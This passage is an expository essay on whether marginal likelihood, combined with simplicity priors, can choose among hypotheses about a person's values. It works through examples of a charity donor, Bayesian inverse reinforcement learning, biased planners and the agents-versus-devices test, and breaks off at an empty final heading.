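# Whether marginal likelihood can be trusted to choose among hypotheses about human values

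## What a hypothesis about values is, and how marginal likelihood scores it

Marginal likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to data before anyone adjusts the hypothesis to fit them. Statisticians use it to compare explanations that all fit the data to some degree. Writers on ethics, psychology and artificial intelligence have proposed combining it with a rule that favours simple hypotheses to decide which account of a person's values best explains their behaviour.

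Inferring human values is hard because nobody observes them. An observer sees behaviour, such as what people buy, how they vote and whether they keep their promises, and has to infer what they want from it. Economists have done this since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference in the 1940s, usually by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Computer scientists call the same task inverse reinforcement learning. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, an online essay, describes the most basic form of the proposal, which is to find the simplest set of goals that best explains what humans do. The essay rejects this as naive, but others have built on it.

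More than one set of goals nearly always fits a person's choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied one of the simplest choices that can show a person's attitude to someone else. A chooser picks one of two ways to split points with a partner who cannot retaliate or bargain. The researchers point out that even here the same pick can come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference.

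### Policies, rewards and planners

A *policy* is a full description of what a person does in each situation. For someone who passes a charity collector on the way to work, the policy might include giving on dry mornings with coins in their pocket, giving when a colleague is near, and walking on when late. A policy describes only conduct, so someone who knew it could predict every donation without knowing why the person gives.

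A *reward function* represents a person's values formally by giving each action or outcome a number for its worth to that person, as a utility function does in economics. The *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into a policy, including the effects of haste, forgetfulness and bias. These terms come from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which expresses the relation as p(R) = π, meaning that planner p, applied to reward function R, yields policy π. In that paper, a policy specifies one action for each situation. In most applied work, and in the examples below, a policy gives probabilities instead.

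An observer who wants to know R also has to guess p, and so has to guess a *planner–reward pair*. The donor may care about the charity's work but forget it when hurried. Or the donor may care nothing for the charity but want the approval of colleagues, and pursue it without error. Or the donor may prefer to keep the money but find a direct request hard to refuse, in which case the mistake is giving, not walking past. Any of these could produce the same record of giving.

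The difference matters once somebody wants to act on the donor's behalf. A friend who set up a monthly bank transfer to the charity would please the forgetful donor, do little for the one who gives to be seen, and harm the one who cannot say no. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, for similar reasons, builders of AI systems often prefer learning a reward function to imitating a policy. Imitation cannot improve on the person's performance, and it carries over badly to new surroundings.

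A *value hypothesis* is any candidate account of what a person wants that also says enough about the planner to predict behaviour. "The donor is generous" predicts nothing unless we add how reliably generous people act on their generosity. In terms of probability, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the chance of a policy given a reward function is undefined until one says how probable the various planners are.

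The commonest way to fill the gap is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For a choice between options A and B with values U(A) and U(B), the formula that Stanley and colleagues use is

p(choose A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ)),

where τ, the "temperature", sets how erratic the person is. With τ at 1, a donor to whom giving and walking on are worth the same gives half the time. A donor to whom giving is worth 2.2 units more gives nine times in ten.

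Two different motives can also make the same choice equally likely. Suppose a chooser can either take 5 points and leave the partner 1, or take 4 and leave the partner 3. A generous chooser, who puts a weight of one half on each person's points, values the splits at 3 and 3.5. A guilty chooser puts the same weight on their own points and none on the partner's, but loses a third of a unit for every point of lead over the partner. This chooser values the splits at about 1.17 and 1.67. The gap is half a unit in both cases, so both choosers take the kinder split with probability 0.62, and observing that choice doesn't help us tell them apart.

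A different choice separates them. Suppose the options are 1 point each, or 1 for the chooser and 3 for the partner. The generous chooser takes the kinder option with probability 0.73, while the guilty one, who is not ahead under either option, picks at random. For this kind of reason, Stanley and colleagues drew their payoffs at random from all 625 games on a grid of 1 to 5 points, and compared 526 candidate utility functions on the results. Varied evidence breaks many ties between value hypotheses, but it cannot rule out degenerate pairs, which reproduce the behaviour without sensibly describing what the person wants.

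### From fit to score

D stands for the observed behaviour and M for a value hypothesis. Most hypotheses leave some numbers unspecified, such as the weight the donor puts on the charity. These numbers are the hypothesis's parameters, w. The *likelihood*, p(D | w, M), is the probability of the behaviour given the hypothesis and particular values of w.

If we set each hypothesis's parameters to fit the data as well as possible and then pick the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, we will choose the most over-parameterised one, which will predict new cases badly. MacKay (2003) explains in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that this happens because more complex models can always fit the data better. For example, we would always choose a hypothesis that gave the donor a separate motive for each morning of the year.

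Marginal likelihood replaces the best setting with an average. The hypothesis has to come with a *parameter prior*, p(w | M), the probabilities it gives to its own parameter values before the data. The score is then

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw,

the likelihood at every setting, weighted by how probable the hypothesis made that setting in advance. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe it as the chance of generating the dataset by drawing parameters at random from the prior. Many authors call it the Bayesian evidence.

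The ratio of two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. It measures how far the data should move an observer from one hypothesis towards the other, and it says nothing about where the observer started. The starting point is the *hypothesis prior*, p(M), the probability given to a whole hypothesis before the data. Bayes' theorem joins the two:

p(M₁ | D) / p(M₂ | D) = [p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)].

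The posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, warn that people often read a Bayes factor as if it were the posterior odds, which is right only when the two hypotheses were equally probable before the data were seen.

Averaging automatically penalises flexibility. In a teaching example from the University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian model choice*, a computer picks either a ten-sided or a million-sided die, with equal chances, and reports a roll of 5. The ten-sided die gives a 5 a probability of one in ten and the million-sided die gives it one in a million, so the Bayes factor is 100,000 to 1 in favour of the ten-sided die. Because probabilities must sum to one, a hypothesis that allows for a great many outcomes must give most of them a low probability.

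When the data single out a narrow range of parameter values, the integral has a useful approximation:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor.

The *Occam factor* is the fraction of a hypothesis's prior range that remains plausible given the data. If a parameter could initially lie anywhere in an interval of width 1, and the data leave only an interval of width 0.1 plausible, the factor is about a tenth. MacKay suggests thinking of a flexible hypothesis as a set of mutually exclusive smaller ones, only one of which remains plausible after seeing the data. The factor is then one divided by the number of hypotheses in the set. It therefore most heavily penalizes hypotheses with wide prior ranges and those that fit the data only with finely tuned parameters.

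### Ten chances to give

Suppose the donor passes the collector ten times and gives nine times. Hypothesis A fixes the chance of giving at 0.9 each time, which means that a Boltzmann-rational donor values giving 2.2 units more than walking on. Under hypothesis B, the donor is also Boltzmann-rational, but the difference in value is left open, with a prior that makes every chance of giving from 0 to 1 equally probable.

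Under hypothesis A, any particular sequence of nine gifts and one refusal has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387. For hypothesis B, one can do the integral or multiply the probabilities of the occasions, each given the ones before it. Under a uniform prior, the chance of another gift after g gifts in n occasions is (g + 1)/(n + 2). The first gift therefore has probability 1/2, the second 2/3, and so on up to 9/10 for the ninth. A refusal at the end has probability 1/11. The product is 1/110, or 0.0091, and is the same wherever the refusal falls in the sequence.

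At its best setting, which is also 0.9, hypothesis B fits exactly as well as hypothesis A, but A's marginal likelihood is still 4.3 times B's. The approximation shows that B scores lower because the data leave an effective width of about 0.24 out of its prior range of 1. Multiplying B's maximum likelihood, 0.0387, by 0.24 gives 0.0093, very near the exact figure.

The result depends on the record. Each probability in the table is for one particular sequence with the stated number of gifts.

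| Gifts in ten | A (chance fixed at 0.9) | B at its best setting | B averaged over its prior | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.091 | 3.8 to 1 for A |
| 9 | 0.0387 | 0.0387 | 0.0091 | 4.3 to 1 for A |
| 8 | 0.0043 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 | 2.1 to 1 for A |
| 7 | 0.00048 | 0.0022 | 0.00076 | 1.6 to 1 for B |
| 6 | 0.000053 | 0.0012 | 0.00043 | 8.1 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 0.0000059 | 0.00098 | 0.00036 | 61 to 1 for B |

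With ten gifts out of ten, hypothesis A has the higher marginal likelihood, even though hypothesis B at its best setting fits nearly three times as well. This is because hypothesis A assigned 93 per cent of its probability beforehand to records of eight gifts or more, while hypothesis B assigned them only 27 per cent, since it made every count from none to ten equally likely. With five gifts, hypothesis B has the higher marginal likelihood, because hypothesis A concentrated its probability on high counts and left almost none for that outcome. B's best fit is 165 times better than A's, which far outweighs the reduction from B's Occam factor of about 0.37.

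Two hypotheses with the same number of parameters can incur different penalties. Hypothesis C says that the donor is generally inclined to give, with an unknown chance of giving between one half and one. Like hypothesis B, it has one free parameter, but for nine gifts in ten its marginal likelihood is 0.018, almost exactly twice B's. C scores higher because it ruled out half the range in advance and the donor's record fits the half that remained. Wagenmakers and Matzke use a similar pair of hypotheses to argue that counting parameters is at best a rough guide to simplicity.

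The 4.3 to 1 ratio in favor of hypothesis A is justified only if someone had a reason to choose 0.9 before the ten mornings, for example because the donor had given at that rate the year before. An observer who sees nine gifts and then sets the chance at 0.9 has fitted a parameter to the data without accounting for it.

Marginal likelihood also can't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same probabilities to the recorded choices, whatever the record. If a colleague is present every morning, the hypothesis "avoiding a colleague's disapproval is worth 2.2 units more" has the same marginal likelihood, 0.0387, as "giving is worth 2.2 units more". The ten mornings are therefore evidence of how strong the motive is, but not of which motive it is.

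### Simplicity inside the score and outside it

The claim that Bayesian reasoning favours simple hypotheses can refer either to the Occam factor, which is part of the marginal likelihood and depends on the data, or to a hypothesis prior that gives simple hypotheses a higher probability before any data arrive. Wagenmakers and Matzke treat these as separate "simplicity postulates". MacKay also distinguishes them, noting that an observer may add a prior bias towards simple hypotheses on grounds of taste or experience, but that the Occam factor operates even when the hypotheses have equal prior probability.

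The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch worked on the prior kind a century ago. In one proposal, Jeffreys gave all laws of complexity m a joint prior probability of 2⁻ᵐ, so the simplest class gets one half and the fifth simplest about 0.03. Wagenmakers and Matzke find this too steep for many fields. They tentatively prefer making each level 1.5 times as probable as the next more complex one, and admit that this figure is based on intuition.

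A more general version measures a hypothesis's complexity by its *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. A hypothesis of length L gets a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival has a prior about a thousand times smaller.

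Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies this approach to values. He describes how to infer the utility function of a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. Each candidate utility function gets a prior that shrinks with its description length. Its likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational agent with that goal would have chosen to put the pattern there. A goal that many other patterns would serve equally well gets little support, because the probability is divided among all of them. The prior penalizes goals tailored so intricately that the pattern is bound to fulfil them. Oesterheld grants that the prior is ultimately subjective.

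The two penalties can favour different hypotheses, as they do for the donor. Measured in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the penalty for nine gifts in ten is 4.7 for hypothesis A (whose marginal likelihood is 0.0387) and 6.8 for hypothesis B, so A leads by 2.1 bits. But A's description must also include the number 0.9. If the description language picks it out from ten equally long round values, that adds 3.3 bits, and if the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long, B now leads by 1.2 bits, or 2.3 to 1. "The simplest explanation" of someone's behaviour can therefore mean the narrowest hypothesis, which here is A, or the one that is shortest to write down, which is B.

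The ranking also depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. If "nine times in ten" is a stock phrase that adds nothing to the description length, hypothesis A keeps its lead. "Generous but forgetful" is a short hypothesis in a language with a word for generosity, but a very long one in a language with words only for limbs and coins. Armstrong and Mindermann note that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other. That constant can be arbitrarily large, and somebody could design a language in which a favoured account of a person's values has the one-character name "0". They call the question of what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem. The prior therefore carries assumptions about which structures are natural. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point with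 the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

For this reason the hypothesis prior needs more defence than the Occam factor does. The Occam factor follows from the parameter priors and the rules of probability, so anyone who rejects it must dispute those priors or reject one of the rules. A prior that favours short descriptions is an additional assumption. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines simplicity. Jeffreys's answer, which Wagenmakers and Matzke endorse, was that scientists act on some such preference whether or not they admit it, and that enough data will outweigh reasonable differences over its strength. The second point holds only when the rival hypotheses predict different data.

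### Three positions

Some writers hold that the right score for a hypothesis is its marginal likelihood multiplied by its prior probability. On this view, an observer wants to know the hypothesis's posterior probability, and other methods either approximate it or answer different questions. MacKay argues for this view most forcefully, and the online series *Model Comparison* develops it from first principles, starting with coins and dice.

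Lotfi and colleagues think marginal likelihood is sound for comparing hypotheses as they stood before the data, but needs repair when the aim is to find which hypothesis will predict best after learning from the data. They propose a modified version as a partial remedy. Other critics worry more about the parameter prior, because its width can change which hypothesis scores higher. This happens in the Lindley paradox, where a significance test counts the data against a sharp hypothesis but the Bayes factor favours it.

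Armstrong and Mindermann take the most sceptical position, specifically about values. They argue that an observer who knew a person's policy completely, and so could learn nothing from further behaviour, still could not determine the person's reward function, even with a preference for simplicity. If they are right, no score computed from behaviour is enough. The observer also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

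## The case for marginal likelihood, and how it has been applied to values

Advocates of marginal likelihood, such as MacKay, argue that its main advantage over other scores is that nobody has to choose how heavily to penalise flexibility, because the rules of probability determine the penalty once the priors are fixed.

### Why the penalty follows from the priors

A hypothesis with a free parameter amounts to a set of narrower hypotheses, so listing them together or separately shouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose an observer thinks two hypotheses about the donor who gave on nine mornings out of ten are equally probable. One is that the donor in effect tosses a fair coin each morning. The other is that the donor has a steady habit, and the chance of giving each morning is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, with each value equally probable.

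The observer can treat the habit as a single hypothesis with a prior probability of one half. Its marginal likelihood is the average over the four settings, 0.0127, and the coin's is 0.00098, so the odds are 13 to 1 for the habit. The observer can also treat each of the four settings as a separate hypothesis with a prior probability of one eighth and add up their posterior probabilities, which gives the same odds.

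Scoring by best fit breaks this agreement. The single habit hypothesis now scores 0.0387, its likelihood at 0.9, and the odds rise to 40 to 1. With four separate habits there is no parameter to fit, so the odds stay at 13 to 1. Two observers with the same beliefs and evidence would disagree only because one of them wrote the beliefs as a list. A fixed penalty for each parameter would restore agreement only by luck, since the penalty needed depends on the data and the parameter prior.

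The penalty can be very large even when both hypotheses fit perfectly. MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Each number could be the last plus 4, or each number x could be followed by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which gives the same sequence. To compare the general ideas behind these rules, MacKay lets the first number and the added number each be any integer from −50 to 50. The probability of the data under "add some integer" is then 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The cubic rule has three fractions to set, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, and its marginal likelihood is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². MacKay gave the two ideas equal prior probabilities, so the odds of about forty million to one in favour of adding an integer come entirely from the marginal likelihoods.

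MacKay acknowledges that the figure depends on the ranges chosen, and replies that no inference is possible without assumptions. The coherence argument therefore shows only how an observer with given priors should treat flexibility, not which priors to have. The series *Model Comparison* begins with a coin that lands heads 16 times in 20. The data favour an unknown bias over a fair coin by about 10 to 1, if every bias was equally probable beforehand. Someone could coherently think fair coins ten times as common as biased ones, and should then end up undecided.

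The argument also doesn't imply that an observer should pick the hypothesis with the highest score. MacKay separates comparing hypotheses from choosing one, and notes that ideal predictions average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This matters for values because a helper who is 60 per cent sure that someone likes surprises should not plan as if certain.

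### Mercury's orbit and hidden dimensions

Advocates often cite a case from astronomy. In the 1840s, astronomers began to find that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. The excess was about 43 seconds of arc per century. Their proposed explanations included an undiscovered planet called Vulcan, rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, and a small change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. Each had a quantity that could be adjusted to match the excess. Einstein's general relativity, announced in 1915, predicted almost exactly the right figure with nothing to adjust.

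Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, worked out what a Bayesian should have concluded in the early 1920s. They took the measured excess, 41.6 seconds with a standard deviation of about 2, from a 1921 paper in which the astronomer Charles Lane Poor argued against relativity. Einstein's theory, by Poor's account, predicted 42.9, which gives the measurement a probability density of 0.16. For the adjustable Newtonian theories, Jefferys and Berger used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, because a much larger effect would have visibly disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. That curve gives the measurement a density of 0.0056, so the Bayes factor is 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein's theory.

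Jefferys and Berger then checked how much their choice of curve mattered. If the curve's width is set to help the Newtonian theories as much as possible, the Bayes factor is still 27.8. If the curve can have any shape that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides, the factor is at least 15. So in this case a reader can reject their parameter prior and still accept the conclusion.

General relativity was unusually easy to score, however, because it had no free parameter, the measurement was precise, and observations of other planets limited what rival theories could predict. Hypotheses about values seldom have any of these advantages. Jefferys and Berger were also analysing a dispute that physicists had settled decades before.

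More generally, marginal likelihood can favour a constrained hypothesis over a more flexible one that includes it as a special case. An observer who goes by best fit will never choose the constrained hypothesis, because it can never fit better than the flexible one. Lotfi and colleagues, who criticise other uses of marginal likelihood, give the example of data that vary along only a few directions, plus noise. For instance, a hundred measurements of a person's body might mostly reflect height and weight. Marginal likelihood converges on the true number of directions as data accumulate, and Lotfi and colleagues consider it more practical here than cross-validation, which scores a hypothesis by how well it predicts data not used to fit it.

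If the donor gives on nine of ten mornings, marginal likelihood favors the hypothesis that the chance of giving is exactly 0.9 over the hypothesis that it could be anything by 4.3 to 1. With 900 gifts in a thousand mornings, the ratio is 42 to 1, growing roughly with the square root of the number of mornings. But if the donor gives on only 800 of the thousand mornings, marginal likelihood favors the unconstrained hypothesis by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Evidence against a false constraint therefore builds much faster than support for a true one. With enough data, the score favors the true hypothesis in both cases, provided that one of the two is true.

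### A record of forecasts

Any marginal likelihood is a product of forecasts, like the one for the donor's ten mornings, as both MacKay and Lotfi and colleagues point out. In logarithms,

log p(D | M) = log p(d₁ | M) + log p(d₂ | d₁, M) + … + log p(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁, M).

Each forecast uses only the observations before it, so a Bayesian is not just rewarding a hypothesis for fitting old data.

With a logarithmic score, forecasters also minimize their expected loss only by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the donor will give tomorrow with probability 0.9. Stating 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.47 bits. Stating 0.99 to look decisive raises the expected loss to 0.68 bits, because the loss is much larger if the donor refuses.

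On this reading, the Occam penalty is the extra loss from having to learn a parameter while predicting. Over nine gifts and a final refusal, the donor hypothesis that leaves the chance of a gift open loses 2.1 bits more than the one that fixes it at 0.9. About three-quarters of that gap arises on the first three mornings, when the open hypothesis still gives too low a probability to a gift. By the tenth morning the two forecasts are almost the same.

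The order of the observations affects the individual terms but not the total, as long as the hypothesis treats the observations as interchangeable. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) consider every way of holding out part of the data, from a single observation to all of them, and score each prediction by the log of the probability it gave the held-out data. The average over all these tests is equivalent to the log marginal likelihood. They also prove that, for interchangeable data, this log score is the only coherent way of scoring predictions. Cross-validation usually holds out a fixed share of the data, and it can disagree with the marginal likelihood. *Cross Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* illustrates this with simulated dice.

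### Inferring rewards from choices

Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' theorem to reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They describe a world with four states in which a reward at any one of three states would explain the same behavior, and conclude that an observer needs a probability distribution over reward functions, not a single best guess.

Their method assumes that the observer knows how the world works, meaning which states a person can be in, what the person can do there, and where each action is likely to lead. For any candidate reward function R, the observer first calculates Q\*(s, a, R), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The person is Boltzmann-rational about these totals:

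p(a | s, R) = e^(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ e^(αQ\*(s, b, R)), summing over every available action b.

The number α, the inverse of the temperature τ, expresses how far the observer trusts the person to choose well. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows a fixed policy, so the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its separate choices. Bayes' theorem then gives

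p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

If people look ahead, their earlier choices can distinguish motives that a single choice cannot. Suppose the donor reaches a corner each morning and can either walk down the collector's street or take a detour that takes half a unit of effort. In the street, the donor can give or walk past. A generous donor values giving at 1 and walking past at 0. A donor who hates refusing values giving at −1, because of the lost money, and walking past at −2. With α at 1, both give with probability 0.73 when they meet the collector, so their behavior in the street can't distinguish them.

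At the corner, the detour is worth −0.5 to both donors, but the street is worth 1 to the generous donor and −1 to the reluctant one. The chance of a detour is therefore 0.18 for the generous donor and 0.62 for the reluctant one. If the two were equally probable beforehand, a single detour makes the reluctant donor 3.4 times as probable as the generous one, and a second raises the ratio to nearly 12.

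Ramachandran and Amir also work out how someone should act on such a posterior. They prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is best for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Before seeing the donor take a detour, a helper who averages the two reward functions would suggest the street, where giving has an average reward of 0. After one detour, that average falls to −0.55, slightly worse than the detour's −0.5, so the helper should suggest avoiding the collector.

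The prior p(R) depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero where most states probably carry little reward. They show that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell is equivalent to using the second prior and reporting only the most probable reward function. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their own method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than that algorithm. The simulated agents were imperfect, either because they had not finished learning or because they planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

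In this method, the marginal likelihood is p(D), the probability of the behaviour averaged over every reward function. In the example, it is 0.40 for a single detour. Ramachandran and Amir don't calculate it, because it is hard to compute and their sampling algorithm uses only the ratio of two reward functions' posterior probabilities. That ratio is enough to rank reward functions under one planner. But an observer who wants to know whether people are Boltzmann-rational or follow some other planner needs p(D) for each planner, which the standard method doesn't calculate.

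The same planner is still in use, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard model. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also adopts it, but drops the assumption that everyone in the data wants the same thing. Its prior lets people share a set of reward weights or have their own, so the number of distinct sets does not have to be fixed in advance.

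### Biases and false beliefs

Boltzmann-rationality treats mistakes as random noise, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) therefore use a richer model of planning in their Bayesian inference. Their hypotheses cover a person's reward function, beliefs about the world, level of random noise and tendency to give in to temptation, all of which they infer together.

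They represent temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, 100 dollars today is worth more than 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is discounted to 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth more than 100 in 30 days (3.4 versus 3.2). When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches to the 100 dollars, which are now available immediately. A "Naive" person doesn't foresee such reversals, while a "Sophisticated" one does and plans around them.

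In one scenario, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats there instead. This is a poor plan whatever Alice prefers, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start. In the other, Beth avoids the tempting shop by taking a longer route to the cafe. A Naive planner explains Alice's walk and a Sophisticated one explains Beth's. Large amounts of random noise could also explain either walk.

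Alice's walk is also evidence of how strong her preference is. If doughnuts are worth 10, k is 1, and the nearer branch is two steps from the start, the tempting branch three steps and the cafe four steps, then Alice will set out for the cafe only if it is worth more than 16.7, and will give in at the shop door only if it is worth less than 20. If the prior allowed any value from 0 to 40, only a twelfth of that range would produce the walk. This fraction is an Occam factor, and it counts against the temptation hypothesis even though that hypothesis explains the walk very well.

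Evans and colleagues found the same effect when they asked people to explain the two walks in their own words, without telling them what the walkers knew or liked. They sorted the answers, from 31 people for Alice and 40 for Beth, into categories such as a false belief about which shops were open, a preference for one branch over the other, and temptation. They compared how often people gave each kind of explanation with the marginal likelihood of the walk under the matching hypothesis. For both walks, the three explanations people gave most often were also the three under which the walk had the highest marginal likelihood. False beliefs and simple preferences scored above temptation, because temptation needs a narrow range of values.

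More background information changed people's answers. In another experiment, 120 people saw two of the walker's earlier trips, which suggested she liked the cafe, and learned that she knew the area. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

The last scenario compares the two kinds of planner. Someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the roundabout route to get there. A model without temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the prior makes large amounts of noise less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the cafe.

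That last comparison is weak evidence. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points on the 54 per cent, so the result is compatible with an even split. More importantly, agreement with human judges supports the model only to the extent that people judge motives correctly. Evans and colleagues chose simple, familiar situations for this reason, and they list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

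### Goals or reflexes

All these methods assume that the person, animal or machine has goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses marginal likelihood to test that assumption. It builds on philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing's behavior from its mechanics and predicting it from its goals. The mechanical description of a falling stone is simpler, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

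Their formal version compares two averages. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs directly into actions. An *agent* has a utility function u, which corresponds to a reward function, and takes the best action for that function except for occasional errors. In the most general form, both averages use the description-length prior, with ℓ for the length:

M_device = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) × p(behaviour | d), summed over devices d;

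M_agent = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × p(behaviour | u), summed over utility functions u.

Each sum is a marginal likelihood, with the choice of device or utility function as the free parameter. The probability of the behaviour under a given u is an average over all possible error rates. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior probabilities, so the probability that the system is an agent is M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

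To test the idea, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis had four equally weighted possible goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis allowed any set of reactions to the last move and to whatever lay directly ahead. The table gives the negative natural log of each marginal likelihood, so lower is better and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

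| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target midway, with agents allowed to switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

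The method also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. These verdicts match common sense, but two of them depend heavily on which hypotheses Orseau and colleagues supplied. When they did not allow the agent to switch goals, its score on the fourth path was 92.1, far worse than the device's 64.5. The same path can therefore be strong evidence for or against goals, depending on whether the agent is allowed to switch between them. On the random path, a hypothesis that made all four moves equally probable would have scored 138.6, better than either candidate, so the 0.92 means only that the device was the better of the two.

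The weights cause a further difficulty because a prior based only on length ignores how long a program runs. A device description can then include a whole planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider replacing the device weights with a *speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs and is easier to compute. But this penalises a device for its computation without penalising an agent with the same behaviour for its planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest changing the weight of each utility function from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to, for example, 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

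For a utility function 10 bits long, this makes the weight about a thousand times smaller, enough to cancel evidence as strong as the triangle's straight run to the balloon. Orseau and colleagues introduce the factor of 2 to prevent misclassification, and nothing in the behaviour justifies it. The coherence argument allows any prior, including this one, but their judgement of what should count as an agent has entered the calculation before the data.

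### Whether people penalise complexity in the same way

If people already weigh explanations by something like marginal likelihood, an observer who does the same is at least making explicit how we interpret each other. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a preregistered study, measured how strongly people penalise complex explanations, though it tested them on dots on a screen rather than human motives. On each trial, participants saw ten red dots scattered around a hidden point, along with two shapes, and had to say which shape the point lay on. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

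When the dots lie equally far from a single point and a line, Bayesian model comparison favours the point, because the line could have produced dots in many other places. The researchers broke this penalty for complexity into four parts: the shape's number of dimensions, its length (which they call volume), its curvature near the best-fitting point, and whether that point lies at its edge. Each of four groups of about 50 people saw a pair of shapes designed to test one part. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 201 new participants and told them to pick the shape closest to the middle of the dots, so that any penalty for complexity would be a mistake.

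A sensitivity of 1 in the table is the exact Bayesian penalty, and 0 is no penalty at all.

| Kind of complexity | Asked which shape produced the dots | Asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Edges | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Length | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People penalised all four kinds of complexity, and kept doing so when told to ignore everything but distance. They are unlikely to have learned this during the task, because feedback came only after every 100 trials and the right penalty improved accuracy by only about 1 per cent. Artificial neural networks trained on the second task showed almost no preference for simplicity.

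People seem to penalise complexity, as Bayesian theory says they should, but in different proportions. They penalised an extra dimension more than four times as heavily as the theory prescribes, and length less than a quarter as heavily. Length is the part closest to the width of a prior range, which mattered most in the examples of Mercury and Alice. Participants whose penalties for dimensions and curvature were closer to the Bayesian values tended to be more accurate, which supports the theory as a standard for this task, though not as a description of how people reason.

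One reviewer objected that the study used only four pairs of shapes and that the task resembled perceptual judgement more than decision-making. The researchers replied that the penalties for edges and curvature vary with the dots from trial to trial, so the test was broader than four pairs would suggest, but they agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth trying. The experiments did not test whether people judge each other's motives in the same way.

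### What the case assumes

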